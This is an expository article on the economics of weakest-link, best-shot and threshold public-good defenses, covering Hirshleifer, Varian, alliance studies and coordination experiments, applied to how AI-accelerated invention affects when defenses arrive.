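# Weakest-link and best-shot defenses: which protections arrive in time when AI speeds up invention

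## Defense as a public good: three rules for combining efforts

Weakest-link and best-shot defenses both protect many people, but they depend on different contributors. A best-shot defense is as strong as the largest single effort behind it, so one capable actor can supply it for everyone. A weakest-link defense is only as strong as the smallest effort, so no one is fully protected until the last participant acts. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the terms in 1983 in his work on the economics of public goods. The distinction matters here because AI may speed up invention far more than it speeds up putting inventions in place.

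Suppose engineers on a low-lying coast invent two flood defenses on the same day, a better storm forecast and a better dyke design. A single weather service can run the forecast and broadcast the results, so everyone with a radio benefits within months. The dyke takes decades, because each landowner has to rebuild their own stretch, some have no money, some do not care, and the sea comes in at the lowest point. The dyke may be the cleverer invention and may save more lives once it stands, but that does not speed up its construction.

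### Public goods and free riding

Both flood defenses are public goods. A public good is a benefit that no supplier can keep anyone from enjoying (nonexcludability) and that one person's use does not reduce for others (nonrivalry). Whiteside's (2009) review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the lighthouse as the classic example, since its light warns every ship that passes.

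National defense works the same way. An army that turns back an invasion protects the taxpayer and the tax dodger next door, and neither gets less protection because of the other. Barrett uses this example in a commentary for Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. People who will benefit anyway have little reason to pay, and he argues that governments exist to get around that problem. Countries have no government above them to do the same. *Why Cooperate?*, another review of the book (Anomaly 2009), points out that pure cases are rare. A frigate that escorts one convoy cannot escort a second one at the same time. Still, people also tend to have little reason to pay for goods that only partly fit the definition.

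Public goods are prone to free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. Military alliances are a well-known case. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) assumed that each member acts in its own interest and that whatever the alliance achieves is at least partly a public good. They concluded that an alliance will spend too little on the common purpose and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share. They supported both conclusions with figures from NATO and the United Nations.

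To predict what self-interested allies will do, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. In a simple example from *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of University of Warwick teaching slides, two allied countries can each defend the whole region or only their own homeland. Defending the region gives each country a benefit B and costs C, which they split if both take part.

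Suppose B is 6 and C is 8. If both countries defend the region, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If only one does, it gets 6 − 8 = −2 and the other gets 6. If neither does, both get 0. Each country does better by not defending the region, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is that neither defends it, even though both would be better off if both did.

If B rises to 10, a country whose ally stays at home gains 2 by acting alone, but a country whose ally acts still does better by staying at home, where it gets 10 instead of 6. If neither country leaves its choice to chance, there are two equilibria, and in each, one ally defends the region and pays for all of it. A Nash equilibrium is a prediction about behavior without enforcement, and it can be a bad outcome for everyone involved.

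### Three rules and a city wall

The ordinary theory of public goods assumed that a community has as much of a good as its members contribute in total. In 1983, Hirshleifer asked how separate efforts combine, and allowed the answer to differ from good to good. He called the answer a "social composition function", while later writers mostly call it an "aggregation technology". A plainer name is "aggregation rule", meaning the rule that turns individual efforts into the level of protection everyone gets.

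His main illustration, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, was an island called Anarchia. The inhabitants live on low ground and fear that the sea will rise. Each can build a dyke along his own piece of shore, but once the water tops the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Everyone's safety therefore depends on the height of the lowest dyke, not the combined height of them all.

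The economist Hal Varian later applied the idea to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, he distinguishes three prototype rules and illustrates each with a city under attack. Under the total effort rule, a single wall defends the city, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. Under the weakest link rule, the wall varies in height, and the defense is only as good as the wall's lowest point. Under the best shot rule, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

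Write x₁ for the effort of the first defender, x₂ for that of the second, and so on up to xₙ, and let X be the protection that all of them get. Then:

- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest effort
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest effort

Suppose three defenders of a city make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. These efforts give it protection of 16 under total effort, 2 under weakest link and 9 under best shot. The table shows what happens when one of the three adds two units of effort, and when a fourth defender joins with an effort of 1.

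| Efforts | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| 4, 5, 9 (the weakest adds two) | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| 2, 7, 9 (the middle one adds two) | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| 2, 5, 11 (the strongest adds two) | 18 | 2 | 11 |
| 2, 5, 9, 1 (a fourth joins) | 17 | 1 | 9 |

Under total effort, extra work adds the same protection whoever does it. Under the other two rules, its effect depends on who does it, and most of the extra work in the table is wasted. The last row is perhaps the least intuitive, because a newcomer who has to hold a stretch of the common wall can lower everyone's protection under weakest link, while an extra wall of any height does no harm under best shot. The table takes the efforts as given, but the rule affects how much people are willing to contribute. Hirshleifer found that voluntary supply falls short of the ideal by less under weakest link than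 under total effort, and by more under best shot.

X is the amount of protection that the combined efforts provide. Varian uses a second function, P, to convert X into the probability that the system works. More combined effort always raises that probability, but each further unit raises it by less. Using two functions separates the question of whose effort counts from the question of how much good a given level of protection does, which are easy to confuse.

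Many real defenses fall between the three rules. In a short correction to his own article, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote down a formula that covers the ground between the sum and the minimum. It ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the rule is total effort. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is weakest link. Weights that shrink along the ranking give a weaker-link rule, under which the smallest efforts count most but the others still count. For example, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, efforts of 2, 5 and 9 give 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. Two more units from the weakest defender would add 2 to the total, while two more from the strongest would add only 0.5. Weights that grow along the ranking give a better-shot rule, under which the largest efforts count most.

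Brooks objects to the island example itself, because a landowner can build a dyke around his whole plot, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever his neighbor does. Suppose the island is a square and two people each own half. Each owner's shore is as long as two sides of the square, and a dyke around his whole plot is as long as three, so the full ring costs half as much again. If one owner builds the ring, the other can use the inner dyke for free and build only along his own shore. Together they build five sides' worth of dyke, while a joint project would need four. On this view, the island is a poor example of a weakest-link good, and part of what its inhabitants gain from cooperating is a saving on construction.

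The objection is a good one for dykes, and it applies wherever a participant can buy separate protection at a tolerable price. In those cases, the minimum rule overstates how much he depends on the others. The objection is weaker for another standard example that Brooks lists, the convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship, because a fast ship that sails ahead leaves the escort behind.

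Which rule applies also depends on what counts as success. After the IRA failed to kill the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it said that she would have to be lucky every time and the attackers only once. Kovenock and Roberson cite this statement to illustrate the view of a government that wants security against every possible attack. For such a government, all the targets of interest to a terrorist group form one weakest-link network, even if it guards each one separately. A government that aimed only to keep the number of successful attacks low would be closer to the total effort rule, even with the same guards and buildings.

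### From economics into international policy

The economist Todd Sandler used the idea to study aid and security. Arce M. and Sandler (2002) sorted regional public goods by aggregation rule in a study of development aid. Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, applied the idea to burden sharing in alliances, counterterrorism and the spread of weapons, and argued that different rules can have profoundly different policy implications.

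The list of rules had grown to eight by the time of *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations (Sandler, 2023). One addition is the threshold rule, under which benefits begin only once contributions pass a certain amount. Sandler's example is an early-warning system for tsunamis. He recommends building up the weakest country's capacity where protection depends on that country. Where protection depends on the best shot, he recommends looking to a rich or dominant country or pooling the efforts of several.

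Barrett's 2007 book *Why cooperate?* brought these rules to a wider readership. It has a chapter each on "single best efforts" (best shot), "weakest links" (weakest link) and "aggregate efforts" (total effort). Deflecting an asteroid is a single best effort, eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, and slowing climate change takes the aggregate efforts of many countries.

Anomaly describes this as a spectrum from goods that one country can supply to goods that need every country. Aggregate efforts fall in the middle because they can succeed without some of the smaller countries. Monaco's emissions, for example, make no real difference to the climate, but a single case of polio there would keep the disease from being extinct. Barrett also concludes that if one failed state can undo everyone's work on a weakest-link good, a stable community of states is itself something like a public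 good.

### Protection in time

These rules treat effort as an amount at a single moment, but defenses also take time to arrive. Someone has to invent a defense, and then operators have to install it. An operator is whoever must do the installing, such as a company, hospital, utility or laboratory. A participant's adoption lag is the time between a defense becoming available and that participant having it in place.

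In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on what rapid AI progress would demand of institutions, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the same burst of research to produce both new weapons and new means of protection. Much of the debate about such technologies is about whether they favor attackers or defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse note, for example, that a drone swarm currently costs far less to build and operate than to protect against.

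Even a perfect defense can come too late. If a weapon becomes usable in March and the defense against it is in force the following March, the defense protects nobody for a year. The exposure window is this period between the day a threat becomes usable and the day the defense against it is in force. A defense arrives in time if it is in force before the threat is usable, and the aggregation rule affects timing because it determines whose effort everyone is waiting for.

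AI could affect defense through compression, the arrival within a few years of inventions that would otherwise have been spread over decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They reason that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort, once it matches the human total, would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. To illustrate the pace, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

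If everything sped up equally, events would happen in the same order. A defense that used to be ready two years before the weapon would be ready about ten weeks before it, which is still in time. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research that relies on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, to speed up more than research that has to wait for slow experiments, as in drug development. They expect people and institutions to speed up least, because people will still think and learn at the same pace and many political bodies keep to rigid schedules. They compare this to a century with all of its actual inventions in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI advisers might help with decisions, but the speed of human thought and institutional schedules would still slow those decisions.

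## What contributors choose under each rule

Some participants would stop short of full protection even with unlimited time, because going further would not be worth it to them. It therefore helps to establish how much each one wants to do before asking how fast they do it.

Varian models the choice as a weighing of private benefit against private cost. Suppose a large company and a small clinic share a computer network, and an intruder would harm both. Each chooses an effort x, which costs it c per unit, and each gains v if the network stays safe. With F as the aggregation rule and P as the function that gives the chance of success, each participant's expected payoff is

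v·P(F(x₁, x₂)) − c·x

where x is its own effort. To get numbers, let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). Under this formula no effort means no chance of success, one unit gives 63%, two give 86% and three give 95%. Each unit removes the same fraction of the risk that remains.

A participant acting alone adds effort until the expected benefit of another unit, v·e^(−x), equals its cost, c. Its preferred effort is therefore ln(v/c), which gives a chance of success of 1 − c/v. If c is at least as large as v, it makes no effort.

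Suppose the company and the clinic both value success at 10, but a unit of effort costs the company 1 and the clinic 5, perhaps because the clinic has no security staff. On its own, the company would make an effort of 2.30 and have a 90% chance of success. The clinic would make an effort of 0.69 and have a 50% chance. The clinic would stop there because further effort would cost it more than it gained, not because it is careless.

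### Weakest link: the least willing participant sets the level

Suppose the intruder can enter through either organization and picks the less guarded one. The company would like a 90% chance of success, but any effort above the clinic's adds nothing. Each will match the other's effort only up to the level it prefers. Without an agreement, the best they can reach is an effort of 0.69 each, which gives a 50% chance of success. Varian's general result is that reliability under the weakest-link rule depends on the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

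The joint optimum is the pair of efforts that maximizes the sum of the two payoffs. The efforts should be equal, because any effort beyond the other contributor's adds nothing. When each contributes x, one more unit from both costs 1 + 5 = 6 and brings the pair 20·e^(−x). These are equal when e^(−x) is 0.3, so the optimum is an effort of 1.20 each, which gives a 70% chance of success.

Without a payment, the clinic would refuse to go along with that, because moving from 50% to 70% would raise the company's payoff from 4.31 to 5.80 but cut the clinic's from 1.53 to 0.98. If the company paid the clinic 1 to make the extra effort, both would come out ahead.

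Hirshleifer's 1985 correction concerns this same conflict. In his original diagram of the weakest-link case, the curves showing each party's preferences had the wrong shape. The party making the smaller effort gains nothing from the other's extra effort, so its curves should have been straight lines. In the corrected diagram, the equilibrium is at the smaller of the two preferred efforts. Between those two efforts, one party can gain only at the other's expense, and the efficient point lies in that range. For the company and the clinic, the range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 and the efficient point is 1.20.

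A 50% chance of keeping the network safe is only the best of many possible outcomes. If the clinic does nothing, the company's effort is useless, so the company does nothing either, and neither can improve matters alone. The same reasoning holds at an effort of 0.2 each, or 0.5. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that every common effort from zero up to the smallest preferred effort is an equilibrium. The network's chance of staying safe could therefore settle anywhere between 0 and 50%. Within that range both organizations prefer more protection to less, so their interests do not conflict, but they may lack confidence that the other will act.

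When participants act in sequence, there is no doubt about which equilibrium they will reach. Suppose the company moves first and the clinic can see what it has done. The company knows that the clinic will match any effort up to 0.69 and nothing beyond, so it chooses 0.69. If the clinic moves first, it also chooses 0.69, and the company matches it. Varian shows that only the best equilibrium remains when participants move in turn, and he notes that Hirshleifer used this argument in 1983 to treat that equilibrium as the reasonable prediction. The argument requires the second mover to observe the first mover's effort, which is easy with dykes and much harder with network security. Cornes and Hartley add that experiments have not supported the idea that groups settle on the best equilibrium for everyone.

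*Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) studies a weakest-link good whose contributors each know their own cost but only the probabilities of the others' costs. A contributor who fears that someone else will contribute less holds back, since anything above the smallest contribution adds nothing. The others expect this and hold back too, so even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

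Protection can fall sharply when participants don't know each other's costs. In the leading example, protection of G is worth G − ½G² to each of two participants, whose costs lie between 0 and 1. If low costs are fairly common (the chance of a cost below c is √c), the formula gives average protection of 1/3, compared with 1/2 if each knew the other's cost. If every cost in the range is equally likely, even the best equilibrium has no effort, although two fully informed participants could average 1/3.

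Talking before contributing can help, but only if participants can share details. Barbieri and Malueg find that when each participant can report its exact cost, honest reporting is an equilibrium and the group does as well as it would with full information. When participants can say only whether conditions are broadly favorable, there is no equilibrium in which they do so honestly.

### Best shot: one provider, but not always the right one

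Now suppose the company and the clinic need a service that detects intrusions, and one service can watch the whole network. Only the better service counts. The company builds one with an effort of 2.30, which gives both organizations a 90% chance of success. The company's payoff is 6.70, while the clinic makes no effort and gets 9. The clinic cannot end up as the provider, because the service it would build for itself has only a 50% chance of success. The company would get 5 by relying on that service, so it would rather build its own and get 6.70.

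The joint optimum is 95%, because the company and the clinic together gain 20 from success and the company's effort costs 1 per unit. The company stops at 90% because it ignores the clinic's benefit. The total effort rule gives the same figures, since the company also provides all the effort under that rule.

| Rule | Best equilibrium | Joint optimum | Who makes the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 50% | 70% | Both, equally |
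| Total effort | 90% | 95% | The company |
| Best shot | 90% | 95% | The company |

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort and concludes that the participant with the highest benefit-cost ratio will be the provider. That holds for the company and the clinic, but it fails when costs are similar. If a bank with a cost of 1.2 replaces the clinic and provides the service, it makes an effort of 2.12 and success is 88%. The company then gets 8.80 without any effort of its own. Providing a better service itself would raise success to 90% but leave the company with 6.70 after costs, so it stays out. There are two equilibria, one with each organization as the sole provider.

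Under total effort, the bank could not remain the only provider, because the company would gain slightly by adding 0.18 to the bank's 2.12. The bank would then cut back, and this would continue until the company provided everything. Under best shot, a small addition is worthless, so anyone who wants to improve on the existing service has to build a whole new one.

Cornes and Hartley show that a best-shot good has one equilibrium for each participant whose preferred level is high enough that nobody else would bother to outdo it. The defense can therefore come from a higher-cost supplier and be weaker as a result. In the example, the company would accept anyone else's service that gave at least a 67% chance of success, so any organization with a cost of up to about 3.3 could end up as the sole provider. At a cost of 3, that organization would deliver a 70% chance of success instead of 90%,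 and each unit of effort would cost three times as much.

Payments can settle who should act. In another example from Cornes and Hartley, two players have incomes of 8 each, and a player's payoff is what it keeps for itself multiplied by the amount of the public good. In either equilibrium, one player contributes 4 and gets 16, while the other gets 32. Suppose the player who expects to provide gives 4 of its income to the other. The incomes are now 4 and 12, and only the richer player can be the provider. It contributes 6, which raises its own payoff from 32 to 36 and the other player's from 16 to 24.

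Acting one after another helps under weakest link but can do harm here. If the company moves before the bank, it can do nothing and leave the bank to provide 88%. It would not do this with the clinic, which would provide only 50%. Varian recommends that the participant with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first, so that the one with the higher ratio cannot leave the job to it. If participants can also choose when to act, each may wait in the hope that the other goes first.

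A best-shot defense can fail completely when no single participant gains enough from it. Suppose a unit of effort costs any participant 12 and success is worth 10 to each. Nobody makes any effort, however many would benefit. With 100 participants, the level of effort that is best for the group as a whole would succeed almost 99% of the time.

### Why weakest-link defenses lag despite less free riding

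In Hirshleifer's 1983 ranking, free riding is mildest under weakest link and worst under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports experiments that strongly confirm his predictions when people act in turn. Hirshleifer used the ranking to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. The ranking seems to conflict with the reputation of weakest-link defenses for lagging, and with the figures in the example, where they give 50% and best-shot defenses give 90%.

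The ranking compares how far participants fall short of what would be best for them jointly, not how well protected they are. A group can therefore come close to its optimum and still be poorly protected. Under weakest link, a participant that does less than the others lowers its own protection too, so it has little to gain from free riding. But protection takes a lot of effort, because everyone has to contribute to each improvement. Varian shows that even the optimal chance of success is lower under weakest link than under total effort, 70% against 95% in this example.

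The ranking also depends on how similar the members are. Suppose everyone values success at 10 and has a cost of 1. Under weakest link, the best equilibrium and the joint optimum are both 90%, whatever the group's size. Adding members multiplies the joint benefit and the joint cost equally, so the group faces the same choice as each member. Under best shot, the provider still chooses 90%, but the optimum is 95% for two members and 99% for ten. Hirshleifer's ranking holds perfectly in this case, and both rules give the same protection.

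Unequal costs change the picture. The next table keeps everyone's benefit at 10 and adds participants with higher costs.

| Costs of the participants | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum | Best shot, equilibrium | Best shot, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 1, 5 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| 1, 5, 8 | 20% | 53% | 90% | 97% |
| 1, 5, 8, 12 | 0% | 35% | 90% | 98% |

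Under weakest link, the equilibrium depends on the highest cost in the group, while the optimum depends on the average cost. Under best shot, the equilibrium depends on the lowest cost, at least when everyone else's costs are too high for one of them to end up doing the work instead. A larger group is more likely to include both someone with very high costs and someone with very low costs. Varian concludes that if costs vary at random, larger systems are less reliable under weakest link and more reliable under total effort.

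Unequal costs can reverse which rule has the larger shortfall. For the company and the clinic, the chance of success is 20 percentage points below the optimum under weakest link and 5 points below it under best shot. The loss in joint payoff is also about three times as large under weakest link. The shortfall in effort, however, is still larger under best shot, at 0.69 units compared with 0.51 for each participant under weakest link.

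So a weakest-link defense can lag without anyone free riding. The clinic gets no protection from the company's spending. It does as much as is worthwhile for it, and that limits the company's protection too. The problem is that security costs the clinic five times as much, which appeals to its sense of duty would not change.

Hirshleifer's warning about best shot still applies when a defense serves many people, because a capable provider may act promptly and still supply much less protection than would be best for everyone together. Suppose the company's detection service protects a thousand organizations that each value success at 10. The company still stops at a 90% chance of success, while the optimum is 99.99%. The improvement would be worth about 1 to each organization, or about 1,000 in all, and would cost the company about 7.

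### Between weakest link and best shot

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that pure weakest-link and best-shot goods are uncommon among international problems. They class protection against computer viruses on a network and the eradication of pests as weaker-link goods, for which extra care by the more careful participants still does some good. They class vaccine development as a better-shot good. The polio vaccines of Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin both had value, so the second-best effort was still useful.

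Cornes and Hartley study a family of rules that covers this whole range with a single number, ρ (rho). With equal weights for all participants, it is

X = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, X is the average effort. When ρ is below 1, the rule is weaker link, and X approaches the smallest effort as ρ falls without limit. When ρ is above 1, the rule is better shot, and X approaches the largest effort as ρ rises without limit. The table applies the formula to the efforts of 2, 5 and 9 from the city wall example.

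| ρ | Efforts 2, 5, 9 | Weakest adds two | Strongest adds two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (limit) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| −5 | 2.49 | 4.70 | 2.49 |
| −1 | 3.70 | 5.35 | 3.79 |
| 1 | 5.33 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.06 | 6.38 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 7.30 | 7.32 | 8.86 |
| Best shot (limit) | 9 | 9 | 11 |

At ρ = −5, the rule is already close to a strict weakest link, and two more units of effort from the strongest defender barely change X. If ρ is negative, X falls to zero whenever any participant makes no effort, but if ρ is between 0 and 1, the others keep some protection. At ρ = ½, for example, efforts of 2, 5 and 9 give an X of 4.9, which falls to 3.0 if the weakest defender stops.

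Under standard assumptions about preferences, Cornes and Hartley find a single equilibrium when ρ is below 1, and typically several when it is above 1. For defenses close to weakest link, having a single equilibrium rules out the long range of bad outcomes, but for identical players it is usually worse than the best weakest-link equilibrium. For example, if players have incomes of 12 and the same payoff as before, private spending multiplied by the public good, each contributes 6 in the best equilibrium under strict weakest link. If the rule is only close to weakest link, each contributes 4 in a group of two, 2 in a group of five and 1 in a group of eleven.

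Under the strict weakest-link rule, a participant who does less lowers X by the full amount, and this threat can hold everyone at a high level. A slightly softer rule weakens the threat because, when all efforts are equal, a one-unit change by one participant changes X by only 1/n. The result that identical participants need not fall short at all under weakest link is therefore fragile.

Free riding also returns when one contributor's effort is worth something on its own. Arce and Sandler model two countries that can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. In one version, a lone unit gives each country a benefit of 2, and there are seven equilibria, including one in which both contribute two units and each is left with 4 after costs. In another version, a lone unit is worth 3 to each country and further units add less. In the only equilibria of that version, one country contributes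 one unit and is left with 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3. Both would prefer that each contribute two units, but either could then gain by contributing less.

Their better-shot game is more favorable to the leading provider. In some equilibria, one country contributes two units and gets 3, while the other contributes nothing and gets 7. In others, the second country adds one unit, which raises the leader's payoff to 5 and leaves its own at 7.

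### Threshold defenses

In a threshold defense, each of n participants chooses whether to adopt, and everyone gains v once at least k have adopted. Best shot is the case where k = 1, and weakest link is the case where k = n.

For any threshold k above one, there is an equilibrium in which nobody adopts, because a lone adopter would use up resources and get nothing. There may also be equilibria in which exactly k participants adopt, because the defense would fail if any of them left and already works without anyone else joining.

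Suppose ten operators each value the defense at 10, and adoption costs eight of them 4 and the other two 12. If the defense needs all ten, it never works, because the two high-cost operators would each lose 2 by adopting. If it needs only eight, the low-cost operators can provide it without them. If it needs seven, one low-cost operator can also stay out, and each would prefer to be the one that does, because it would gain 10 instead of 6.

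Under a threshold defense, operators may therefore hold back either because they doubt that enough others will adopt, as under weakest link, or because they hope that others will do the job, as under best shot. Self-interest also leaves no margin. With exactly k adopters, a single failure or withdrawal brings the defense down, and no outsider has a reason to pay for a spare until that happens.

### Which rule have alliances followed?

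Economists can test the theory's predictions about military spending. Under weakest link, an ally should match the smallest effort among its partners, up to its own preferred level. Under best shot, it should spend little on the common defense once a partner provides enough. Under total effort, it should respond to its partners' combined spending.

In *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994) devised a statistical test to tell best shot from weakest link. They applied it to the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente from 1880 to 1914, the Warsaw Pact from 1963 to 1987 and NATO from 1961 to 1987. Their model allows for joint products, meaning the same spending can produce both a shared benefit and a private one. For example, a navy may deter the alliance's enemies and also patrol its own country's coast. Joint products make the test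 harder because a country that spends heavily may be doing so for its own private benefit.

Later work suggests that an alliance's rule can change. *The role of aggregation technologies in the provision of supranational public goods* examines NATO from 1955 to 2006 and finds that it followed a best-shot rule until 1970 and a total-effort rule afterwards. The timing roughly fits NATO's change of strategy in 1967, when it began to rely less on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which depended mainly on the United States, and more on conventional forces.

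The American Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan announced in 1983 for a shield against nuclear missiles, could have marked a return to best shot, since one country would build the shield. Dutheil de la Rochère, Josselin and Rocaboy (2014), in *SDI, NATO, and the Social Composition Function*, found no such change in data from 1970 to 1990. They conclude that the shield was a public good for the United States but not for NATO as a whole. A defense built by one country is best shot for a group only if it also covers the group.

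These studies infer the rule from how allies behaved, but spending also has many other causes, such as domestic politics and the economy. So the studies support the claim that the rule depends on strategy and coverage more strongly than the claim that any alliance followed one rule exactly.

### Two questions to ask of any defense

Spending data is rarely available for a new defense, but we can largely identify its rule by asking whether everyone loses if one participant stops and whether everyone gains if only one improves.

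| Does everyone lose if one stops? | Does everyone gain if only one improves? | Likely rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, whoever it is | Only if it is the weakest | Weakest link |
| Yes, by as much as it contributed | Yes, whoever it is | Total effort |
| Only if it is the main provider | Only if it overtakes or already is the best | Best shot |
| No | No | Perhaps none: the harm may be private |

The last row is easy to overlook because people often call a defense weakest link when they mean only that some operators are slow to adopt it. Suppose a hospital fails to install a software update and criminals lock its records. If other hospitals run separate systems, whether the first one updates makes no difference to them. The harm to that hospital and its patients may be severe, but every other hospital is protected once it installs the update itself. If the criminals can use the first hospital's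 systems to reach the others through a shared network, the answer to the first question becomes yes, and the slowest hospital puts the others at risk.

Two answers of "no" can also come from a threshold defense that is far from its threshold. If a defense needs 80% of operators and only 30% have adopted it, one more or one fewer makes no difference to anyone else. We can distinguish this case from private harm by asking what would happen if half of the remaining operators adopted the defense, and then if all of them did. If existing adopters would become safer at some point, the defense has a threshold; otherwise, each operator is protecting only itself.

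## What groups do in experiments

In theory, a weakest-link group can settle at any common effort from zero up to the level its least willing member prefers. Economists have run experiments since the 1980s to see where real groups settle. The participants, mostly students, choose their efforts privately and earn money that depends on what the whole group did.

### Three rules with two players

Hirshleifer ran an early test himself, with Glenn Harrison. They suspected that the aggregation rule was part of the reason people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, pairs of players contributed under total effort, weakest link and best shot. The theory predicted their contributions well under all three rules when the players moved in turn, but when they decided at the same time, they made only partial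 progress toward the theoretical ideal.

One would expect that difference under weakest link, because a player who submits a sealed bid has to guess what the other player will do.

In a best-shot game, a first mover who leaves the whole job to the other player might offend people's sense of fairness. Bargaining experiments had already started a debate about whether game theory must account for fairness. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, point out that the rival explanations of the bargaining results lead to markedly different predictions for other games in which players move in turn. How people divide a sum of money is therefore a poor guide to whether they will leave a best-shot defense to somebody else.

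### Why large groups slide to the bottom

Most later work on weakest-link problems uses the minimum-effort game, which comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. A player earns $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone picked, minus $0.10 times their own number. The table gives some of the payoffs.

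| Own choice | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.90 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| 5 | – | $1.10 | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| 3 | – | – | $0.90 | $0.50 |
| 1 | – | – | – | $0.70 |

Any number is an equilibrium if everyone picks it, and everyone earns most when all pick 7. The players know all the payoffs, so they are uncertain only about what the others will choose (Crawford 1997, *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*).

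That uncertainty was enough to keep the large groups from coordinating on high numbers. Van Huyck and his colleagues ran seven sessions with 14 to 16 players each, and after the third round the lowest choice was 1 in every session. By the tenth round, 72% of the players were choosing 1. In 12 of the 14 pairs that played the same game with a fixed partner, both players came to choose 7.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) pooled these results with those of several later experiments. The next table gives its figures for the fifth round. The last column, calculated from the payoffs above, helps to explain the pattern.

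| Group size | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 | Confidence needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | about 95% |

Suppose for simplicity that everyone chooses either 1 or 7. A player who picks 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if all the others pick 7 and loses 60 cents if any of them picks 1. Picking 7 makes sense only if the chance that all the others pick 7 is at least one half. A player in a pair therefore needs to be only 50% sure that the partner will pick 7, while a player in a group of 16 needs to be about 95% sure of each of the 15 others, if they decide independently. So a person who is 90% sure of each other player should choose 7 in a pair and 1 in the large group.

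In the model Weber uses, each player moves part of the way from their own last choice toward the group's last minimum, so if one player starts low, the others lower their choices too. After that, no single player can bring the minimum back up. If one player in ten starts low, about a fifth of pairs will include such a player, compared with about four fifths of groups of 16.

Pairs can also fail to coordinate on high effort if effort costs a lot. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which two players chose efforts between 110 and 170, and each earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost per unit of their own. They coordinated well at 170 when a unit cost 0.1, but chose 110 about half the time when it cost 0.9. Choosing 170 over 110 is worthwhile if the partner is at least 10% likely to choose 170 too at the lower cost, or at least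 90% likely at the higher cost.

These results only partly support Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest link. He was right that people have little reason to free ride, and pairs mostly behave as he expected. Larger groups still fail because members don't want to make an effort that somebody else will probably waste by doing too little.

### Higher rewards

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, looked for ways to rescue groups that had already failed. They put students into "firms" of four, and in each of 30 rounds every student chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. A student lost 5 points for each hour of hard work, and everyone in the firm received a bonus for each hour chosen by the member who chose the fewest.

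For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 points, barely more than the cost. At that rate, a student going from 0 to 10 hours has to be 94% sure that each of the other three will do the same to expect a gain. By the tenth round, the minimum was zero in 45 of the 58 firms. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most of the firms. At a bonus of 10, the student has to be only 79% sure of each colleague.

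Of the 48 firms whose bonus was raised, 33 had a higher minimum ten rounds later. The raise worked less well in the firms that needed it most, the 38 whose minimum had been zero. By round 20, all four members were working the full 40 hours in 15 of these firms, but 11 were still at zero. Firms whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve.

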